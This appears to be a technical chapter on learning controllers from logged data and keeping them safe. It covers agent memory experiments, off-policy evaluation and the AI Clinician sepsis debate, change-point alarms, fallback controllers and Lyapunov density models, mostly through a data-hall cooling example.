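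The other remedy is to add excitation by moving the fans deliberately, as the Google team did for three hours. *A Historical Perspective* reports a condition under which an adaptive system stays bounded despite disturbances:

level of excitation > k₀ × largest disturbance,

where k₀ depends on the design. A noisier hall therefore needs larger test moves, which operators may be less willing to allow.

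### Keeping the new loop close to its data

A designer can also limit how far a new controller takes the system from the recorded conditions. Ramadan and Anitescu (2025), in *Dampening parameter distributional shifts under robust control and gain scheduling*, apply this idea to robust control, which designs one controller to work for a set of possible models. The set usually comes from data or a grid of operating points. If the system is nonlinear, a new controller can drive it to states where none of these models applies, which undermines the guarantee of stability.

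Their method adds a penalty to the usual control cost. Let Γ_data be the covariance matrix of the states and inputs in the record, which describes how widely they vary and how they vary together. Let Γ be the same matrix for the system under the new controller. The design minimizes

control cost + γ · tr(Γ_data⁻¹Γ + Γ_dataΓ⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and γ here sets the strength of the penalty. The program uses an approximation of this formula that standard software can solve efficiently.

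With a single variable, the penalty is r + 1/r, where r is the new variance divided by the old one. It is 2 if the variance stays the same and 4.25 if the variance quadruples or falls to a quarter. So the penalty discourages the controller from entering unfamiliar conditions and from holding the system so still that new data become uninformative. The controller also adds a small random signal to its inputs, which provides some excitation.

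Ramadan and Anitescu tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables, in which the input's effect reverses when the first variable falls below about −0.7. They ran 1,000 simulations of 500 steps each and counted a run as unstable if the state reached a magnitude of 100. No runs were stable with a standard controller designed for conditions near zero, compared with 61.8% with the robust controller and 94.3% with the version that has the penalty.

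The improvement is large, but the test covers one small artificial system with one penalty strength, and nearly 6% of runs still failed. Like other methods that stay close to their data, this one adds little evidence about better ways to run the plant. Ramadan and Anitescu describe the penalty strength as a balance between exploration and exploitation. A designer could move the controller gradually by refitting the models after each small change, although the experiment didn't test this.

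### Language-model agents that store their own episodes

The most direct recent experiments on self-written records come from language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. Many of these agents save records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for a new task. The model doesn't change, so any effect of the records comes through the examples.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the third identifies types of network attack. They found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembles the stored answer, which they call "experience-following". This helps if the stored answer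 was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and saving the new answer gives later tasks another bad example.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples. The team compared four rules for adding entries: add nothing, add everything, add what a language model judges good, or add only what passes a check against the correct answer. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer. The team also tried deleting entries that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period, entries that had led to poor results over at least five retrievals, or both. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

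| What the agent stores | What it deletes | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | Nothing | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers a model approves | Nothing | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| | Rarely used | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| | Poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| | Both | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |
| Answers that pass the check | Nothing | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
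| | Rarely used | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| | Poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| | Both | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for health records and driving, even though it left the health-records agent with 2,411 entries instead of 100. Checking answers against the truth before storing them gave much better results with fewer entries. Deleting entries with poor results helped when the check was reliable, but in the network task it reduced performance by more than seven points when a language model was the judge. A poor judge can both admit bad entries and delete good ones.

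To measure how much stored errors mattered, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent using its own answers did worse than this error-free version from the start. The gap widened during the run when the agent stored everything or relied on a model's approval. With the strict check, the agent gradually caught up and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

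The widening gap is consistent with errors spreading from one entry to the next. But copying is harmful even without that spread. When the team added noise to the starting examples, performance dropped within 500 tasks even for an agent that stored nothing new.

The strict check also compares each answer with the known correct one, which an operator rarely has. A data hall's thermometers can show that an aisle stayed cool, but not whether another fan setting would have kept it cool with less power. An agent that stores only successes also learns nothing from any type of task it always fails.

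### Stored episodes and stored advice

An agent can also store rules that it derives from its episodes, such as "check the cabinets first". A rule is shorter than a full episode and easier to reuse, but a mistaken one can affect many tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule could return after it is deleted. If the agent followed the rule and stored the resulting episode, that episode remains in memory, and the agent can derive the same rule from it again.

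Their alternative stores only episodes and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent either reads similar episodes directly or derives advice from them and discards it afterwards. A selection program chooses between these options, and between kinds of advice, based on what worked on similar tasks.

The team tested three models on text versions of household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The table shows its success on separate test tasks after the last round, averaged over three runs. ReAct is a baseline agent without stored experience, and ExpeL is an earlier method that stores general insights.

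| Model | Tasks | ReAct | Stored episodes | ExpeL | Advice rebuilt for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 7.2 | 54.7 |
| | WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 |
| | ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| | WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| | ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
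| Gemma-4-31B-it | ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| | WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 53.3 |
| | ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 54.1 |

Memory usually helped, despite the paper's title. Stored episodes beat the baseline in all nine settings, and ExpeL beat it in six, including five of the six with Qwen and Gemma. ExpeL failed strikingly with Llama on ALFWorld, where success fell from 29.3% to 7.2%. Stored advice alone can't explain this drop, because another agent that stored its own rules scored 42.7% with the same model and tasks. However, that agent did worse than the one with stored episodes in seven of the nine settings.

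A more direct test compared two versions of the new method, one that discarded its advice after each task and one that kept it for later tasks. Keeping the advice lowered success in all four settings, by 28 points for Llama on ALFWorld and 12 on WebShop, but by only 3 and 7 points respectively for Qwen. This is good evidence that stored advice can do harm, though it doesn't show whether the harm came from reusing old advice or from errors that reappeared in new advice.

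Wang and colleagues traced each rule back to its "parents", the stored rules that the agent had in view during the episodes it derived the new rule from. They flagged a rule if the success rate on test tasks that used it was at least five percentage points lower than on those that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

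This is only an association. Agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, and new rules derived from those tasks may also apply mainly to hard ones. The parent rule and the new rule would then both have low success rates even if neither contained an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how many rules were in each group.

Screening the advice had mixed results. On WebShop, having another model vet each new rule before storage raised the success rate of an agent with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted rules to the agent that rebuilds its advice lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Qwen succeeded on 23% without advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with deliberately wrong advice. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task, so the test is weak evidence of how much harm wrong advice does.

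### Records altered by an outsider

An outsider who can change or add entries can influence a controller without touching its software, and may need only a few entries. If rewards range from −100 to 0, changing one moves an average of 400 entries by at most 0.25, but an attacker would choose a situation with little data. If the record has no entries for low fans in a heatwave, a handful of invented ones would be all the evidence the controller has, and a single one is enough to change a table that keeps only the best return. Provenance checks, such as cryptographic signatures on sensor readings, can guarantee that an entry came from a known device and hasn't been altered since, provided the keys stay secret. A signed reading can still be false, for example if the thermometer is next to a heater. Corruption-robust learning methods allow for some false entries and limit their effect. For example,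 the median of five entries stays within the range of the genuine ones if no more than two are false. The guarantees for these methods typically cap the extra loss at an amount that grows with the share of false entries, as long as the genuine ones cover what a good policy needs. The methods give no protection where most of the relevant entries are false, and one that discounts unusual entries may also discount the only genuine record of a shutdown.

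## Testing a controller on the record before it is used

Before a new controller runs their data hall, operators want to know how it will perform. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from episodes in which another policy chose the actions. It puts no servers at risk, but it usually relies on the same record that the controller learned from.

### Four ways to estimate performance

*Importance weighting* averages the returns in the log, but gives more weight to episodes in which the logging policy happened to act as the new policy would. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the usual form. With π for the new policy and β for the logging policy, the weight of an episode is

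w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / β(a₀ | s₀)] · [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] · …

and the estimated value of the new policy, over N episodes with returns G, is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ wG.

The dynamics cancel out because they are the same under both policies, so the method needs no model of the hall. But it needs the logging policy's probabilities, β, which must be above zero for every action the new policy might take. A PID program always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so β is zero for every other setting, and this method can't use its log to evaluate a controller that behaves differently. In medicine, as *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, nobody knows the probabilities with which clinicians choose treatments, so researchers have to estimate them.

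*Fitted value estimation* learns the value of the new policy from the log with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

and then averages the results over the recorded starting states. It uses every entry, and it has no maximum to favour overestimates. But the fitted function must be right about the actions that the new policy prefers. In the hot hall, a straight line would still value low fans at −1, and the test would approve the setting that shuts the servers down.

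An engineer can also run the new policy in a simulator fitted to the log. That assumes the simulator is accurate wherever the new policy goes, but training tends to steer a policy towards the simulator's errors.

*Doubly robust* estimators start from a fitted value and correct it with weighted log entries. For a single decision, the formula is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ [ Q(s, π(s)) + w · (r − Q(s, a)) ].

Suppose the new policy always runs the fans at medium, and the fitted value for medium is −1. Operators chose medium at random in 20 of 100 logged hours and earned −2 each time. Each of those hours has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of zero, so the average correction is 20 × 5 × (−1) / 100 = −1. Adding this to the fitted value gives an estimate of −2, which is correct. The method is right on average if either the weights or the fitted values are right. But if the operators had never chosen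 medium, there would be no correction and the estimate would stay at −1.

### How long episodes use up the log

Suppose the new policy always takes the action that the logging policy took 80% of the time. The two agree throughout a 20-step episode with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Of 1,000 logged episodes, about 12 match the new policy throughout, and the rest have a weight of zero. If the new policy causes a shutdown in 5% of episodes, there is a 54% chance that none of those 12 contains one. A day in the data hall has 288 steps, so even 99% agreement at each step leaves about 55 days out of 1,000 with nonzero weight.

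The *effective sample size* measures how much evidence remains:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Twelve equal weights and 988 zeros give 12. If the non-zero weights are unequal, the result is lower than their number.

Each matching episode in this example has a weight of 87, so the plain formula's estimate depends heavily on how many episodes happen to match. If every episode earns 100, the estimate is 69 with eight matches and 139 with sixteen. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N and would give 100 in both cases, but it introduces some bias in small samples. With only one matching episode, the estimate is that episode's return.

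Another refinement weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that step. This helps in a data hall, which produces a reward every five minutes, but makes little difference in medical treatment when the only reward is for the patient's survival at the end.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the loss on hospital records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test set had a non-zero weight under the policy they had learned. These patients were also atypical, staying for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients at every step.

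### Faults that the test shares with the training

Holding back part of the log for testing shows whether a controller has memorised chance patterns, but it doesn't reveal a fault that affects the whole log. In the compressor example, importance weighting gives the same 1.1% risk for never boosting the fans as the raw log does, when the true risk is 10%. If a pump never failed while the log was being recorded, neither the training data nor the test data contains a failed pump.

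Changes over time are easier to detect, provided the engineer doesn't split the log at random. In the earlier fan example, the effect starts at 0.100 degrees per point and falls by 0.002 every month for a year. A random split puts entries from every month in both parts, so a model that learns the yearly average of 0.089 looks correct on average. If the engineer instead trains on the first nine months and tests on the last three, the model learns 0.092 but the effect in the test data averages 0.080, so the test shows that the model overstates the cooling by 15%.

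Splitting by site can expose dependence on one building's sensors or one hospital's recording habits, but not a fault that every site shares. If doctors everywhere give the sickest patients the largest doses, those doses will look harmful in the held-out hospital as well. A split by time can't test for changes that happen after the last entry. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that a learned policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if treatment standards shift.

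### The AI Clinician

The best-known test of this kind involved the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). The program summarises 48 variables every four hours, assigns each summary to one of 750 states, and chooses among 25 dose combinations. It counts how often each action led from one state to another in 80% of the admissions, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. It then finds the best policy in the resulting model, with a reward of 100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

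The team built 500 versions and scored them by weighted importance sampling on the other 20% of admissions. They chose the version with the highest lower confidence bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units, where the outcome was survival to discharge. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had matched the recommendations. The team concluded that the AI Clinician's choices were, on average, reliably better than the clinicians'.

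A rough formula from Gottesman and colleagues converts such values into mortality m for patients who stay T steps:

value ≈ γᵀ · (100 − 200m)

With the paper's discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and about 14 steps per patient, the clinicians' value of 56.9 implies a mortality of 17%, close to the recorded 16.4%. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 implies a mortality of about 1.4%. Even without discounting, it would imply 8%, about half the recorded rate. Changing the doses of two treatments is unlikely to save that many people, so a more plausible explanation is that the test gave most weight to patients who were less ill or stayed only briefly.

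To keep every patient in the test, the team let the evaluated policy depart from its recommendation 1% of the time. This removes the zero weights but adds little information. In the 20-step example, it would raise the effective sample size from about 12 to 17.

### Objections and replies

Gottesman and colleagues published their analysis in 2018, before the AI Clinician paper appeared, and Komorowski, Celi and Faisal worked on both. Gottesman's group trained a similar policy on data from the same hospital and found that its score depended on the estimator. A fitted model valued the policy at about 70, although with their discount factor even zero mortality would be worth only about 50. A weighted doubly robust estimator also rated the policy above the clinicians. With an estimator that used no model, the policy lost its advantage, and never treating anyone scored best. When evaluating the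 no-treatment policy, that estimator gave weight only to patients who had received neither treatment, and they were the healthier ones.

Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations was equally weak evidence. When the team plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, as it should be if the recommendations were good. But the curve looked much the same with random doses or no treatment in place of the recommendations, because sicker patients receive larger doses and most of the recommended doses were so small on the chart's scale that they looked like zero.

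The policy itself was also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed the same problem in the AI Clinician paper's own results, where giving no drugs outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They rebuilt the system with hourly data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one case, the rebuilt system recommended no treatment for several hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. They also objected to the AI Clinician's use of four-hour summaries. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the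 same four hours, the entry can show the drug alongside a normal pressure, and a program could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the test of the no-drug policy includes only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In simulations, their model predicted 22.47% mortality, and actual mortality was 22.5%. They stressed that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

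Some of this is convincing, since the rebuilt system used different patients and a different time step, and one patient's chart proves little. The defence of the score is weaker. Patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses throughout may have been less ill in other ways. The simulated mortality came from running the clinicians' own policy through the model, so it hardly tests what the model predicts for the AI Clinician's doses. And if an estimator can rank giving no treatment above the clinicians' care, its scores can't establish that another policy is better than theirs.

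Agreement among several estimators doesn't prove that a controller is better. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that a successor, AI Clinician II, beat the clinicians and the original under three methods. All three relied on the same log, and two used the same fitted value function. The team had to restrict the statistical weight given to each patient to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, which suggests how uneven the weights can become.

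### Checking for particular dangers

Engineers can also check, without estimating survival, what a policy recommends in situations that experts already consider dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four such hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* and counted how often clinicians' decisions had met the definitions.

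| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and probably too little fluid, none given | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and probably too much fluid, maximum dose given | 9,409 | 37.4% |

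Across all 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, which reduced its total to 18,929. Some of the clinicians' decisions counted as unsafe may have been reasonable, since clinicians tended to tolerate low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The check covers only states that patients reached under the clinicians' care, and a different policy could lead patients into other states.

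The same paper's value estimates are hard to accept. They are 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the clinicians. If the reward still ran from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and 0 would mean that about half died. In the hospital's data, about a fifth of patients died.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) consider a different hazard in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Learned policies choose the vasopressor dose from the patient's current state alone, so they may recommend a sudden large change from the previous dose. The team modified a related policy to make such jumps less common. A survival estimate could easily miss this hazard, because clinicians who avoid abrupt changes leave few examples of what follows one.

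Trials with current patients have started cautiously. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a passive evaluation in which off-duty clinicians reviewed the program's output on batches of patient data. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next study, which was designed to run the program in real time at the bedside in four units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists the questions for clinicians, including whether the dose seems appropriate and whether they would intervene if a machine gave it automatically. The answers could reveal doses that clinicians consider dangerous, but not whether following the program's advice saves lives.

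A larger study used reinforcement learning to identify when to start a second vasopressor, vasopressin, and linked an earlier start to 19% lower odds of death in hospital. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that this result doesn't show that the program makes better decisions than clinicians.

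### Replacing the old policy only with a margin

*Safe policy improvement* turns the estimate into a rule for deployment. The operator keeps the old policy unless a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value exceeds the old policy's performance. For N independent episodes whose weighted returns lie between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

V ≥ V̂ − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. If returns lie between 0 and 1, b is the largest possible weight. The table shows how many 20-step episodes reduce the margin to 0.05 at 95% confidence.

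| How often the logging policy takes the new policy's action | Largest weight | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 600 |
| 98% | 1.5 | 1,300 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 41,000 |
| 80% | 87 | 4.5 million |

The first row is equivalent to trying the new policy on the real system. Bounds that account for variance need less data, but they could still require about 210,000 episodes in the last row. Small changes to existing practice will therefore pass the rule far more easily than large ones.

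Comparing many candidates requires more data, since one of them may pass by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5% with 500 candidates, each needs a δ of 0.0001, which takes about three times as much data as testing a single candidate at 5%. The AI Clinician's developers avoided part of this problem by testing their chosen version on a second database.

Komorowski and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the patients. This can fail badly when few patients contribute to the estimate. If only 12 patients received treatment that matches the policy and all survived, every resample shows 100% survival and the interval has no width, even though a true mortality of 22% would produce 12 survivors one time in twenty. In the safety study by Festor and colleagues, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the bootstrap estimates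 for the original AI Clinician were both 99.5. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals may be biased.

All these bounds also assume *stationarity*, meaning that future episodes will have the same starting conditions and dynamics as the logged ones. If the filters clog after the last entry, the bound still describes the hall with clean filters. The bounds assume independent episodes too. A 20-month log contains about 600 days, but neighbouring days share the same weather and filters, so they provide less evidence than 600 independent trials.

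### Testing a controller that keeps learning

The estimators above evaluate a fixed policy, but Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, so a test of Monday's version might be of little use in judging Friday's. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) proposes *offline learner simulation*, which uses a log to test the learning process itself. The simulation is judged by its fidelity and efficiency.

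A simple version groups the log entries by state. When the learner chooses an action, the program goes through the entries for the current state in random order until it finds one with that action, and discards the entries it skipped. It then gives the learner the recorded reward and next state. The learner can update its policy before choosing again.

If operators chose one fan setting 80% of the time and another 20%, each simulated step uses an average of 1.25 log entries when the learner picks the common setting and 5 when it picks the rare one. A log of 1,000 entries then lasts about 800 steps for a learner that always picks the common setting, but only about 200 for one that always picks the rare setting. The simulation is therefore shortest for the learners that differ most from the operators, which are the ones that most need testing, and it can't include an action that no operator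 took.

Exact matching also fails when states never recur. Tang and colleagues instead use a learned model to identify underlying states in complex observations, and report better results than simple replay in preliminary experiments. The simulation then depends on how well that model distinguishes states. Replaying in random order also mixes entries from before and after any change in the hall, so this kind of test can't measure how quickly a learner would detect clogged filters.

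## Detecting mismatch in operation and handing over control

Tests on a log can't cover changes that come after its last entry, so operators also need checks that run alongside the controller. Suppose the data hall has a learned controller, with the old PID program as its *fallback controller*, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when a check fails. Every five minutes, the software

1. gets a proposed action from the learned controller and checks whether the record contains similar states and actions;
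2. compares the new sensor readings with the model's last prediction;
3. tests the proposed action against fixed limits;
4. sends the action to the fans and valves if it passes, or hands over to the PID program if it doesn't.

### Comparing the state and action with the record

A common version of the first check fits a *density model* to the record, which estimates how common each combination of state and action is. The action passes if

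P(s, a) ≥ c,

where c is a threshold the designer sets. The distance to the nearest recorded case can replace the density, with the problems of scale that affect looking up past cases. Pessimism in training also discourages unfamiliar actions, but it can't raise an alarm when the hall enters an unfamiliar state.

If 1% of the recorded combinations fall below the threshold c, an unchanged hall will fail the check about three times a day. Lowering c causes fewer false alarms but allows actions supported by less evidence. Like a distance limit, the check hands over control most often in rare conditions.

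The check can't detect changed dynamics either, because the formula doesn't include the next state. Suppose the record contains hundreds of cases in which the aisle stayed at 24 °C with the fans at 50%. If the filters have since clogged, the aisle warms to 24.8 °C at the same fan speed, but the check still passes the action. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Lyapunov Density Models* that staying within the data's distribution doesn't guarantee that a learned model is accurate.

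### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The second check would find an error of 0.8 °C in this example, but only after the fans had run at the wrong speed for five minutes. It also has to distinguish a real change from noise. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single error e (the measured temperature minus the predicted one) exceeds a threshold. A *change-point test* adds up evidence over several readings. One standard version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score

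S ← max(0, S + e − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k makes the score fall back towards zero when the errors are only noise. Engineers usually set it to half the change they want to detect.

The table shows the average time between false alarms in an unchanged hall, and the average delay before an alarm when the predictions become too low by 0.2 °C or 0.8 °C. These averages apply when errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and k = 0.1 °C.

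| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Delay, change of 0.2 °C | Delay, change of 0.8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error above 0.6 °C | 2.6 days | 3.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| One error above 0.8 °C | 110 days | 2.6 days | 10 minutes |
| CUSUM, h = 1.0 °C | 3.3 days | 52 minutes | 10 minutes |
| CUSUM, h = 1.6 °C | 66 days | 82 minutes | 14 minutes |

The CUSUM detects small changes much faster but has no advantage for large ones. Raising h from 1.0 to 1.6 makes false alarms 20 times rarer but delays detection of a small change by half an hour. In a real hall, false alarms would probably be more frequent than in the table, because errors tend to come in runs. If the model does not include sunlight, for example, every reading on a sunny afternoon may be slightly too high.

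Daily retraining can also hide gradual wear from this check. If the model learns each day that the fans have become slightly weaker, its predictions stay accurate while the hall's cooling capacity shrinks. Engineers would need a separate alarm on the fans' estimated effect. That estimate is also unreliable if the fan speed hardly varies, as with the adaptive controllers that drifted under good regulation.

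In their replay study, Yang and colleagues used a change-point test to choose training data. A guarded controller uses the same kind of test to trigger the handover of control.

### Limits on actions and states

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. Let g(s, a) be the amount by which a state or action exceeds a limit, so negative values are safe.

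- A hard limit requires g(s, a) ≤ 0 at every step.
- A probabilistic limit requires P(g(s, a) ≤ 0) ≥ p.
- A soft limit only discourages breaches, for instance through a penalty or a cap on the expected total.

The software can enforce a hard limit on fan speed by refusing any command outside the permitted range. A temperature limit is harder to enforce because temperature depends on how the hall responds. One method from robust control is to assume a maximum prediction error and tighten the limit by that amount. If the aisle must not exceed 30 °C and predictions are never wrong by more than 0.5 °C, the controller may only plan for temperatures up to 29.5 °C. Once clogged filters cause errors of 0.8 °C, the tightened limit no longer guarantees that the aisle stays within 30 °C.

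A probabilistic limit on each step can allow a higher risk over a whole day. If each five-minute step has a 99.9% probability of being safe and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a day is 25%.

A limit that applies only to the next step can also let the system enter a state from which it can't recover. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) gives the example of a drone flying towards a tree. If the software only checks for a collision at the next step, it lets the drone fly straight on until it's too late to turn. Control engineers prevent this with *barrier functions*, which exclude both unsafe states and states that inevitably lead to them. The long-range calculation is done in advance, so the controller only has to check one step at a time.

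### Lyapunov density models

The density check also ignores where an action leads. Suppose an aisle is at 26 °C and the designer has set c to 0.05. The low fan setting has a density of 0.10 there, but it leads to a hot state where even the most familiar action has a density of 0.001. The medium setting has a density of 0.06 and leads to states where the controller can always find an action with a density of at least 0.08. The check allows both settings, even though the low one takes the hall out of the recorded conditions one step later.

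A *Lyapunov density model* scores each action by the least familiar situation that will follow, assuming the controller makes the best choices from then on. Kang and colleagues define the ideal version as

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over all steps t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The negative logarithm turns low densities into high scores. The low fan setting scores −ln 0.001 = 6.9 and the medium setting scores −ln 0.06 = 2.8. The controller may only take actions that score at most −ln c, which is 3.0 here, so it has to choose medium.

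The program can calculate G by repeating an update much like the one for value estimates:

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min G(s′, a′) },

where the minimum covers all actions a′ in the next state s′. Each repetition looks one step further ahead.

The guarantee follows from two properties of the finished function. First, G(s, a) is never below −log P(s, a), so any action that meets the threshold has a density of at least c. Second, every action can be followed by another whose score is no higher. A controller that starts below the threshold can therefore stay below it indefinitely.

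Planning several steps ahead with an ordinary density check does not give the same protection. Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning horizon, there is a system and a dataset for which the controller reaches a state with almost no data for any action. This happens just beyond the horizon, even if the controller has exact models of the dynamics and the data distribution.

The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics and a correct G. In practice, a program has to learn G from the same record, so G can itself be wrong about unfamiliar actions. Kang and colleagues add a conservative term to the training to reduce this problem and prove a weaker guarantee for a learned G. If training discounts the future, the guaranteed density falls over time. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.05, it drops to about 0.0003 after 100 steps, even with no other error.

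How far the method restricts the controller depends on how the recorded actions were chosen. Kang and colleagues tested this on a simulated system that spirals away from its target without control. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, the model allowed only a small region around the target at high densities. When the data came from a controller that kept the system stable, most of the well-recorded region remained available. A log from a well-run PID loop should therefore suit the method, though it may leave the new controller little room to improve on the old one.

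The experiments simulated a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a diabetic patient's blood glucose. In each task, the controller planned with a model learned from a fixed dataset and was tested with the Lyapunov density model, an ordinary density check, a check on the disagreement between several models, and no check. The Lyapunov density model gave the highest reward in all three tasks, both at each method's best threshold and in total over a range of thresholds.

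The outcome still depended heavily on the threshold. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, reached its goal with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one. An operator would have to find the moderate setting without letting the hall overheat. The results also come from only five runs per task. The team counted failures such as falls to measure how often the system left the recorded conditions, since the data contained mostly successful states.

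None of this helps if the dynamics change, because G depends on where each action led when the record was made.

### A certificate for variables missing from the record

As in the compressor example, an unrecorded condition can make a risky action look safe. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) describes an action that is always safe in good conditions but safe only 10% of the time in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally common. The operators take the action only in good conditions, so it is always safe in the log. A controller that can't tell the conditions apart would take it in both, and it would be safe only 55% of the time. A density check would allow the action, because the log contains many examples of it.

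Their method needs a reference policy π. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode if the controller takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The controller may take an action only if

Q(s, a) ≥ Σ π(a′ | s) Q(s, a′),

which means that the action is at least as safe as π's choices are on average. At least one action always qualifies, since the safest action can't be worse than the average.

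Suppose π would keep the system safe with a probability above 1 − ε if it ran from the start. Jing and Nakahira prove that if π instead takes over at any given later step, it keeps the system safe from then on with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This probability is averaged over everything that could happen before the handover, so the risk may be higher in the state where the handover actually occurs. If π is the fallback controller, the guarantee limits the average risk of handing over to it at any given time.

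Q is difficult to calculate when a variable is missing. One option is to use a recorded *mediator*, a quantity through which the action has all its effect. In a data hall, this might be the measured airflow, provided that the fans affect the temperature only through airflow and the hidden condition doesn't affect airflow directly. The proof also assumes that, given the current measurements, the hidden variable is independent of its own past. A failing compressor will probably still be failing five minutes later, so the guarantee doesn't cover it unless the measurements reveal the failure.

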